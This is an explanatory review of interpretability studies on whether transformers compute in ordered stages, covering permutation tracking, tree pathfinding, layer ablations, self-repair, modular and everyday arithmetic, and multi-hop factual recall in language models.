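In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas predicted what a layer sweep would show for several methods a model might use. Their models read a sequence of permutations (rearrangements) of three or five objects and had to give the resulting order. The researchers changed the first permutation and ran the model on the altered sequence. During that run, they restored the original activations at one layer, for all positions up to some point, to see whether the original answer came back.

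The table shows how many positions, counted from the start, a researcher would need to restore in a sequence of eight. In this example, the parallel method gathers everything in its second layer.

| Restored after layer | One at a time | Combining neighbouring groups | Fully parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the one-at-a-time method, the third position holds the product of the first three permutations after layer 2. The next step reads only that position, so restoring the first two positions at that point no longer affects that step. In the grouping method, a parallel scan, the number of positions doubles with each layer.

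Li and colleagues trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sequences of 100 permutations. The required stretch grew exponentially with depth, as the grouping method predicts. The share of final states that a probe could read also grew exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models used the one-at-a-time method or the fully parallel one.

Some models combined the scan with a shortcut. Every permutation is even or odd, depending on how many two-object swaps it takes to produce it, and counting the odd permutations in a sequence gives the parity of the result. These models computed the parity in their early layers and used a scan for the rest. The evidence is that they showed the usual exponential pattern when the original and altered sequences led to results of the same parity, but a pattern that looked roughly parallel when the parities differed.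 Models without the shortcut showed the exponential pattern in both cases. Which method a model learned could depend solely on the order of the training data.

Li and colleagues call these patterns necessary but not sufficient for each method. Most of their analysis used a 12-layer model, which can't carry out a hundred dependent steps at one per layer, so it is not very surprising that they found no one-at-a-time processing. The more informative result is that the models divided the work as a scan would.

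### Climbing a tree one level per layer

A trained transformer can also take one step per layer. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model with one attention head per layer to find paths in 16-node trees. The prompt lists the tree's edges as pairs of nodes, then gives a goal and the root, and the model writes out the path from root to goal. The model solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

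Suppose the path is 1 → 4 → 7 → 9. To choose the first step, the model works backwards from the goal. The first layer records each edge's starting node at the position of its end node, and copies the goal, 9, to the last position. The head in layer 2 finds the edge that ends in 9 and copies its starting node, 7. The head in layer 3 finds the edge that ends in 7 and copies its starting node, 4, which is the correct first step.

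On this account, the head in layer 3 should contribute only the node two edges above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing, replacing each head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant distance from the goal. The model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges, the longest that the five remaining layers can trace. This establishes what each layer contributes. A direct test of the link between layers would put a different node into layer 2's output and check whether layer 3 then retrieves that node's parent.

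On longer paths the model works less sequentially. It also starts climbing from other nodes at the same time, stores the pieces of path at otherwise unused positions, and joins overlapping pieces at the last position. Patching the stored pieces after layer 4 had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little on paths of five, and a clear effect on longer ones, as expected if the model uses the pieces only when it runs out of layers.

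The last two layers also apply a rule of thumb that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. Each edge lowers the score of its end node and raises the score of its starting node, except that edges leaving the current node have neither effect. For most nodes inside the tree, the two effects roughly cancel. A child of the current node doesn't have its score lowered, so its score rises overall if it has children. This rule needs no chain of steps, so "one level per layer" describes well how this network handles short paths, but not how it handles every tree. Brinkmann and colleagues also analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards.

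### Skipping, repeating and reordering layers

If layer 5 carries out one stage of a procedure and layer 6 the next, swapping the two layers should break the procedure, and skipping layer 5 should leave layer 6 without the result it needs. If the model still answers correctly after the swap, the two layers probably don't carry out dependent stages, unless the network has a spare copy of one. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that they do, because each layer was trained on the output of the layer before it and may fail on unfamiliar input whether or not the stages are dependent.

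*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which language models still worked surprisingly well after layers were skipped or neighbouring layers were swapped, except at the very beginning and end. One group removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on a general knowledge test. Performance on mathematics fell more in all these experiments, which fits the idea that mathematics depends more on steps that use the results of earlier ones.

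Repeating layers makes most sense in looped models, where every pass uses the same weights. Zhou and colleagues ran extra loops in three of the models in which they had swapped states, and accuracy fell from 100% at loop 32 to 61% after one more loop and 22% at loop 64. Models trained with a randomly chosen position as the target still had 99.8% accuracy at loop 64. Failing after extra loops thus doesn't count against step-by-step computation, because the three models had computed the answer in steps but their training had never required them to keep it.

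In back-patching, researchers copy a late layer's activation into an earlier layer and let the model continue from there, so that it can attempt a stage again. If the first stage's result becomes available only after the layers that could use it, back-patching should correct some wrong answers. Researchers have used this method mainly on multi-step factual questions.

### Whether language models use depth to combine results

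Csordás and colleagues tested, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B, whether large models use later layers for later steps. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the contributions of the layers after it. Layers in the first half strongly affected later layers, while those in the second half had little effect on one another. When they skipped layers only at earlier token positions and measured the effect at later positions, skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect. These layers seem mainly to refine the prediction of the next token.

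They also replaced the stream at one position with an uninformative average, to find the last layer at which the model still needed that token. If the network followed a staged procedure in the arithmetic example, we would expect it to need the 2 until a later layer than the 4. On their arithmetic problems, a smaller Llama model needed all the numbers until about the middle of the network, whichever step they belonged to. This is evidence against the model fetching each number only when its step comes. But a network could copy all the numbers to one position first and still combine them there in order.

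For a broader comparison, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later positions. The score did not rise with the number of steps in factual questions or with the difficulty of mathematics problems. However, each level had only 20 examples, and the measure is coarse. If a model combines results as a scan does, four steps take only one more round than two, which would be easy to miss in an 80-layer network.

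Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models do not break problems into subproblems and recombine the solutions. Their experiments support the weaker claim that harder problems don't visibly shift the work to later layers. The architecture doesn't prevent such a shift. All the models they trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps, though a fine-tuned Llama mostly did not.

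### Shared parts without an order

A compound task might also reuse the circuits of simpler tasks. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a transformer on ten string operations and searched for a circuit for each. In theory, "repeat", which turns ABC into ABCABC, is "copy" done twice. The repeat circuit copied strings with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit never solved a repeat task.

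The two circuits shared 42% of the smaller one's neurons. Random selections of the same sizes would share about 20%, so there is some reuse. But the copy circuit shared 57% with the circuit for reversing a string, a task with no obvious copying step.

Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either. The merged repeat and reverse circuits reached 78% on "echo", which writes the last symbol twice, while the separate circuits reached 6% and 0%. This is evidence of modularity, but it doesn't show that the network performs one operation and then another, because repeating a string and reversing it doesn't produce an echo, and a merged set of neurons has no order. Showing that the network reuses a circuit as a stage would require changing the result of the supposed copying step and seeing the next operation act on the changed string.

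### When later layers compensate

Compensation can distort the results of all these tests. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, backup heads take over when name movers are disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same behaviour between whole attention layers in factual recall, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network and might be expected to encourage backups. In a layer sweep, a value can therefore seem to stop mattering before the next stage has finished using it, because later layers compensate for the damage. In the hold test, compensation can hide a bypass.

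Self-repair has several explanations. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of it to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. Disabling a head can make the stream smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges everything else in it. The rest of the repair was noisy and varied from case to case. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit responded more strongly as more name movers were removed, while comparable random heads did not. Freezing eight selected heads at their normal outputs prevented part of the repair, lowering the model's preference for the right name by 0.90 points.

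Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many apparent backups are counterweights that were active all along. Suppose a counterweight neuron contributes −4 to the right answer's score while an earlier component is active, and 0 when that component is removed. A backup neuron contributes 0 while the component is active, and +4 when it is removed. Removing the component completely raises both contributions by 4, so this test can't distinguish the two neurons. Removing half of the component's signal does distinguish them, because the counterweight moves to −2 while a backup that switches on only when the signal is completely gone stays at 0.

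Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually in four language models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, 52 of them as counterweights and 16 by passing the signal on. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the response at two intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test were counterweights. The graded response in *Conditional Co-Ablation* also fits this account. But Ahmad and colleagues' claim that self-repair has a single explanation goes further than their evidence. They selected directions for a connection with words for truth and falsity, and the responses were proportional only within the normal range of activations.

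If they are right, even small, realistic changes set off some compensation. A counterweight would also pass a careless version of the first test, because it changes when the earlier component changes. Researchers therefore need to predict the next stage's value, such as 26, and not just that it will change. They can also repeat an order test with the components outside the candidate procedure frozen at their normal outputs.

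### Stages without sharp boundaries

A stage can span several layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of a large Qwen model from those of a smaller one, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model apparently spreads similar work over more layers. In such a model, skipping one layer might remove only a small part of a stage, and a layer sweep would then show a gradual decline even if the next stage depends on the first.

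Neighbouring stages can also overlap. Zhou and colleagues froze each position of their looped models as soon as its state became readable, as if that stage were complete. In models that otherwise kept their answers well, accuracy on the final state and output fell from 100% to between 4% and 6%. Freezing each position four loops later did not reduce accuracy. After their answers appeared, the earlier positions were evidently still making changes that the later positions depended on, while the next answers were already becoming readable. A recurrent network that solves mazes showed the same pattern. It solved none of 32 mazes when each pixel was frozen as soon as its answer appeared, but all 32 when each pixel was frozen four iterations later.

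## Arithmetic: one staged method or many rules at once

Researchers have studied addition with many of these methods, and they disagree about how networks do it. Some describe a single procedure with ordered stages, while others, sometimes studying the same language models, describe many simple rules that act at once. The evidence for stages is clearest in small networks that learn only modular addition.

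### Adding numbers as angles

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. On a clock face, *p* is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on modular addition with *p* = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

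They found that the network places numbers on a circle. The number *a* gets the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, and the whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets the angle between consecutive numbers. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, then combines the two inputs:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

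Finally, it scores every possible answer *c* by

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

Take *a* = 3, *b* = 5, *p* = 7 and *k* = 1. The number 3 lies at 154° and 5 at 257°. Together they make 411°, which is a full turn plus 51°, the angle of 1. The scores agree:

| *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

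The right answer's margin over the neighbouring answers shrinks as *p* grows. With *p* = 113 and *k* = 1, the neighbouring answers would score above 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies (five in the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed). In the small example, adding the scores for *k* = 2 to those for *k* = 1 gives the right answer a total of 2.00 and no other answer more than 0.40.

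The intermediate values here are the cosine and sine of the combined angle, which a lookup table would not need. Nanda and colleagues give four kinds of evidence for these values. The vectors for the numbers consist almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies, and the attention weights and neurons are periodic too. The output weights use ten directions in the MLP's activations, two for each frequency, and the predicted cosine or sine of the combined angle explains over 90% of the variation along each direction. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow simple products of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

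The fourth kind of evidence comes from changing the network. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the residual stream route that let the inputs bypass the MLP left the accuracy unchanged. The output therefore depends on the combined angle, as the last stage requires. The evidence about how the network multiplies the cosines and sines is less direct.

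### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks differ in that multiplication. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with *p* = 59. Some used the method above, which the paper calls the clock, while others used a method it calls the pizza.

A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. In the example, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies at 206°, half of 411°. The sum 0 + 1 has the same answer, but its midpoint lies directly opposite, at 26°. Doubling either angle gives 51°, the angle that represents 1. The network can approximately double an angle using only absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. An MLP computes absolute values easily, whereas the clock method requires multiplying one input by the other, which attention makes possible.

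Averaging leaves a trace in the scores, which become

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

For 3 and 5 the extra factor is 0.62, so all seven scores shrink but 1 still scores highest. When two numbers are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and all the scores are close to zero. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though their sums differ.

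Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the methods apart. A pizza network depends on the sum of the two input vectors, so a small change to either vector has the same effect on a score. In a clock network, the effect of changing one input depends on the other. They therefore compared the slopes of the scores with respect to the two inputs. They also measured "distance irrelevance", which is near 0 if the right answer's score depends mainly on *a* − *b* and near 1 if it doesn't.

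| Measurement | Network with fixed, even attention | Network with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the slopes | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |
| Method | pizza | clock |

With only one circle kept, the first network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained about 99% of the variation in the reduced network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The full network avoids these errors by running several pizzas in parallel, each of which fails on different input pairs.

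Both methods have ordered stages, and their first and last stages are the same. Finding that a network places numbers on a circle and produces periodic scores therefore doesn't establish which method it uses. Many networks may use neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular representations, and only 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left the other solutions for later study.

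A network can also look disorganised because researchers have chosen the wrong variables. Modular multiplication seemed to need waves at all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the network turns multiplication into addition by using the discrete logarithm, the power to which one must raise a fixed number to get the input. With *p* = 7 and the fixed number 3, the logarithm of 3 is 1, and the logarithm of 5 is 5 because 3⁵ = 243 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The logarithms add to 6, and 3⁶ leaves a remainder of 1, as does 3·5 = 15. When the inputs are described by their logarithms, only a few frequencies matter. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric method in an image generator trained to add, so the method isn't limited to transformers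 that output numbers.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of sums. These heuristics are many memorised rules that each recognise a pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of suitable answers.

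The researchers studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with all four basic operations. Each number was a single token, and they used only prompts that the model answered correctly. To find the circuit, they replaced the activation of one MLP or attention head at a time with its activation from a random prompt such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed.

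In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. With all other components set to their averages, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. A probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. In each of these later MLPs, 200 neurons (about 1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to that operation.

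Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers. Some neurons respond to the result. For example, one is active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. The researchers call such neurons direct heuristics because they promote answers themselves. Other neurons, called indirect heuristics, respond to a single input number, for instance when it is even or lies in a certain range, and often pass on information for later processing.

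Suppose a model calculates 226 − 68 using three rules. One raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 160, and a third raises the scores of numbers ending in 8. All three raise the score of the correct answer, 158, while only two raise the score of 148, 157 or 168. No rule uses another's output, so they could act in any order.

An automatic procedure compared the inputs that most activated each neuron with the inputs to which each rule applies. It matched a neuron to a rule if the two sets overlapped by more than 60%. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons matched at least one type of rule.

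Nikankin and colleagues then ran two ablation experiments to test whether these neurons matter where their rules apply. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on prompts covered by that rule fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. In the second experiment, they disabled the neurons that best fitted the rules that apply to a single prompt. This reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons for rules that don't apply.

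The rules also help explain errors. Nikankin and colleagues found that prompts the model answered incorrectly had more associated neurons on average than those it answered correctly, contrary to their expectation that it might fail when too few rules applied. However, the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower on the incorrectly answered prompts. Some neurons stay inactive on inputs where their rule should apply, and others promote the right answer too weakly.

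To see how the rules develop, the researchers examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest at which they found it to be good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final rule neurons appeared gradually. Across these versions, the final rule neurons already present accounted on average for 79% of the total contribution of all the rule neurons. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every version. The modular addition network developed differently. It first memorised its training examples, then built the trigonometric circuit alongside the memorised solution, and finally dropped the memorised solution. Pythia could have used another method before step 23,000, but it would not have been good at arithmetic then.

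These experiments are good evidence that the neurons contribute where their rules apply. The evidence that the rules are unordered is weaker, because the ablations measure only the final answer. Disabling an early neuron would also reduce accuracy if a later neuron used its result. The indirect heuristics suggest that some later neurons do depend on earlier ones. The classification also can't rule out a trigonometric method, since a neuron that responds periodically to the sum could be labeled as following a rule about the result's remainder.

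### Two paths for 36 + 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced which features in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another when the model adds 36 and 59. The resulting attribution graph has parallel paths with stages within them. On one path, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for the last digits activate a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths combine near the output to give 95.

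Two partial results can determine an exact answer. If the approximate path limits the sum to the ten numbers from 89 to 98, and another path gives a last digit of 5, the sum must be 95.

The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of selected features in the model. Reversing the feature for the final 6 suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the approximate path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But reversing the feature for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6. Reversing features may also push a model outside its normal range, so its exact answers are hard to interpret.

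A better test used a different prompt, in which the model predicts the year of a journal's volume 36. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Suppressing the original feature instead had a weak direct effect on the output, but the effect through later features was strong enough to change the prediction, which supports a link between stages.

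There is also a mathematical reason to expect an intermediate step. Suppose a neuron adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and becomes active when the total is above zero. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the two pairs of sums contain the same four contributions and so have the same combined total. So it can't be active only when the sum is 5. A model can get around this by first detecting particular pairs of numbers, such as 6 and 9, and then grouping the pairs that have the same sum. The argument assumes that the contributions are added, so it doesn't apply if attention multiplies them.

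The researchers see this graph as support for a collection of heuristics. The separate paths fit that interpretation, but within the last-digit path, later features use the results of earlier ones.

### Trigonometry in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that language models use a version of the clock. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three, they found numbers represented as a helix, with one component that grows steadily and four that repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 95, the component with period 2 shows that the number is odd, and the one with period 10 shows that it ends in 5.

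One test of whether GPT-J uses this representation replaced a number's real activation with a helix fitted to it. In the best layer, the helix raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with a similar number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The representation is probably incomplete, since it did worse than a standard statistical summary of the same size (principal component analysis) on some other tasks, including integer division.

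Kantamneni and Tegmark describe four stages in how GPT-J adds two numbers, *a* and *b*. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own positions, and attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy them to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answers.

Path patching provides some of the evidence for the last two stages. MLPs 14 to 18 affect the answer mainly through later components, while MLPs 19 to 27 affect the scores more directly. The important neurons in the earlier group also respond mostly to *a* and *b* separately, and those in the later group mostly to *a* + *b*. This is evidence that GPT-J, one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, does not use a wholly unordered set of rules.

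However, this evidence doesn't establish that the models use the clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the trigonometric multiplication, and they note that Nanda and colleagues couldn't either. Without isolating it, they can't distinguish the clock from the pizza or from a set of smaller rules that builds the same helix. The helix for *a* + *b* also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that a model might use the clock alongside other methods.

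The three descriptions partly overlap. A rule for even numbers is a coarse version of a component with period 2, and the last-digit path corresponds to period 10. But Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic features are only part of the mechanism, and Anthropic's graph includes features for numbers that begin with 9, which are hard to represent with a few waves. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contrasts heuristic accounts with more structured, digit-by-digit ones and considers the question open. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same rule neurons are used for sums written in symbols, words and code. If they are, the rules are more general than memorised patterns for one notation, but they could still be unordered.

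### Is a sum of rules an algorithm?

One could object that a bag of heuristics is an algorithm too. A program could check every rule, add up the resulting scores and choose the highest. That is a definite procedure in the broad sense, and one of its steps even depends on another, because the final sum depends on the rules' outputs.

But every transformer ends with such a sum and runs its layers in a fixed order, so neither fact can distinguish a staged method from an unstaged one. A method is staged if one rule uses an intermediate value that another rule produced. If no rule does, the model carries out a procedure without ordered intermediate values, and "first it finds the last digit, then it finds the answer" is a wrong description of it.

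Nikankin and colleagues use "algorithm" in a narrower sense, for a robust method that works on all inputs. But a method can be reliable without having stages. In the example of 89 to 98, two parallel rules can give an exact answer, and the modular addition network, which adds scores from five frequencies, is almost perfectly accurate. A staged method can also fail often if one of its stages is unreliable. Llama3-8B's errors are therefore evidence that its method is imperfect, but not that it lacks stages.

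### Finding stages among the rules

An interchange intervention could test the two-path account more precisely than reversing a feature. Take 36 + 59 as the base and 43 + 24 = 67 as the source. The predicted answer depends on what the patch carries:

| What the patch brings from 43 + 24 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 95 |
| The last digit of the sum, 7 | 97 |
| The approximate size of the sum | 65 |
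| Both | 67 |
| Only the last digit of the first number, 3 | 92 |
| Only the last digit of the second number, 4 | 90 |

An answer of 97 would show that the site affects the last digit. If the site acts only through the later features for "ends in 5" and "is 95", holding those features at their original values should return the answer to 95. If it directly raises the scores of numbers ending in 7, the answer should stay at 97 or at least move towards it.

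A similar test would work for the whole bag of heuristics. Researchers could disable an early group of rule neurons twice, once with all later neurons free to change and once with them frozen at their usual activations. The damage should be about the same both times if the rules are independent, but freezing should prevent much of the damage if later rules depend on the early ones. Freezing also blocks self-repair, so researchers would again need to check whether the later neurons, when not frozen, change to the values the rules predict.

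Problems with an intermediate value that isn't the answer would also help. When a model adds only two numbers, the main result an early stage can pass on is *a* + *b* itself, so an intermediate value is hard to tell from an early version of the output. Anthropic's researchers also examined (4 + 5) · 3, where features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 but also help to produce 27. Replacing only the sum in brackets with the one from (2 + 6) · 5 should give 8 · 3 = 24, while copying the answer from that second problem would give 40.

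The carry in long addition is another such value. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a one-layer transformer, analysed earlier by Quirke and Barez, that adds five-digit numbers but fails on rare cases such as 77778 + 22222, where the carry from 8 + 2 passes through all the remaining digits. A deeper network could pass the carry along one digit at a time or combine groups of digits in parallel, as a scan does. Changing the carry halfway along and checking the digits to its left would test whether the network uses it, and a layer sweep could help to tell the two methods apart. The language models discussed here avoid this problem on small sums because they treat each number as a single token. Their results may not apply to models that split numbers into digits, because those models need some way to handle carries.

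## Multi-step questions and hidden thought steps

Unlike small sums, factual questions that need two lookups have an intermediate value that is easy to distinguish from the answer. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model might first retrieve Texas and then Austin. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the value between two hops, here Texas, the bridge entity.

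According to the hop-by-hop account, the model retrieves the bridge entity, such as Texas, in its earlier layers and uses it in later layers to retrieve the answer. The main alternative is that the model uses a direct association. If training has linked Dallas and the word "capital" closely enough with Austin, the model can answer without using Texas.

### Looking for the bridge entity

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the two hops in six models from the Llama and Pythia families. A typical question was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They started with 82,020 questions and removed those that a model could answer with part of the question missing. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono may be relying on a direct association between the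 song and her.

They then used Patchscopes, which prompts the model to describe what an activation represents, to find the first layer at which each entity was readable. For four of the models, the table shows the average first layer on questions they answered correctly and the share of questions in which the entity was readable at any layer.

| Model | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Bridge entity at the last token | Answer at the last token |
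|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | 8.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| Llama 2 13B (40 layers) | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| Llama 3 70B (80 layers) | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | 5.4 (75%) | 11.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |

In all six models, the bridge entity became readable at "Imagine" before the answer did at the end of the question, as the hop-by-hop account predicts. The middle column fits that account less well. If the model looks up Yoko Ono from John Lennon at the last position, John Lennon should become readable there first, but in three of the six models the answer came first. This comparison is rough because the averages cover different sets of questions, and the bridge entity may arrive in a form that Patchscopes doesn't detect.

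Biran and colleagues tested whether information passes from "Imagine" to the last token by blocking attention between them in windows of seven layers. They also looked for the bridge entity at the last token in two other ways. At least one of the three methods detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions. Only the blocking provides causal evidence, and it blocks all information from the "Imagine" token, including the song title itself, so a model that links "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono would fail in the same way.

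The models answered some questions wrongly even though they could recall both facts separately. Biran and colleagues suspected that the bridge entity had appeared too late, after the layers that store the second fact. They therefore used back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and runs the model again from there. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token.

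These percentages are generous, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. The explanation is also less certain than the improvement. In all four Llama models, back-patching helped more at the last token than at "Imagine", so the second hop may be the weaker one. The bridge entity appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones in only four of the six models.

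More evidence comes from *grokking*, in which a network starts to handle new examples long after it has memorised its training data. According to Biran and colleagues, *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) describes a circuit similar to theirs in a small transformer trained on synthetic facts until it grokked. So a transformer can learn the hop-by-hop method, but a language model trained on ordinary text may learn something else.

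### Swapping Texas for California

The Anthropic team that traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced the Dallas question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together promote Austin. The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to the features for saying "Austin", which bypasses Texas.

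The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. Finding the state and choosing the type of answer are therefore independent parts of the question, and only the chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin has an order.

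They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas question and activated the California features from the same question about Oakland. The model answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than reading Texas from an activation, because it shows that a later stage can use a state to find its capital.

However, Sacramento is also the answer to the Oakland question, so the patch might have carried part of that answer. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing features that represent California and not those for saying "Sacramento". Taking the California features from a question with a different second step, such as "the largest city of the state containing Oakland", would reduce it further. A patch that carries the state should still lead to Sacramento, while one that carries the answer should lead to Los Angeles.

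The swap doesn't show how much the model normally relies on Texas either. To measure this, researchers could hold one value fixed while changing another, as in the earlier tests of order:

| Intervention | Answer if the model uses only Texas | Answer if it uses only the direct link |
|---|---|---|
| Replace Texas with California | Sacramento | Austin |
| Replace Dallas with Oakland and hold Texas fixed | Austin | Sacramento |

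The first intervention shows that the route through Texas can override the direct link, at least when researchers activate the California features strongly enough. The second would measure what the direct link contributes. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning coexists with "shortcut" reasoning on this question.

The Dallas question was also chosen from the method's successes, and the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports a similar split between early and late features in graphs for the Dallas and Oakland questions and a few other prompts. Early features often stayed the same when the entity changed (64%), whereas features that promote a particular answer lay much deeper, at layer 16.4 on average. This fits the hop-by-hop account, but a model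 that associated the question directly with the answer could use late answer features just as well.

### When the answer appears first

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the hop-by-hop account rests too heavily on two-hop questions. They used MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops, each listed with the facts it needs. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, and kept only questions whose single-hop parts the model also answered correctly. As in the earlier study, they used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which an entity was readable.

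If the model works hop by hop, the first bridge entity should become readable before the final answer. The table shows the average layer at which each becomes readable, measured at the last token of the question's subject for the bridge entity and at the last token of the question for the answer. The last column gives the share of questions in which the answer came first, among those where both were readable.

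| Model and hops | First bridge entity | Answer | Answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two | 4.35 | 8.38 | not given |
| GPT-J, three | 3.60 | 5.05 | not given |
| GPT-J, four | 5.37 | 9.47 | not given |
| Llama 3, two | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% |
| Llama 3, three | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3, four | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% |

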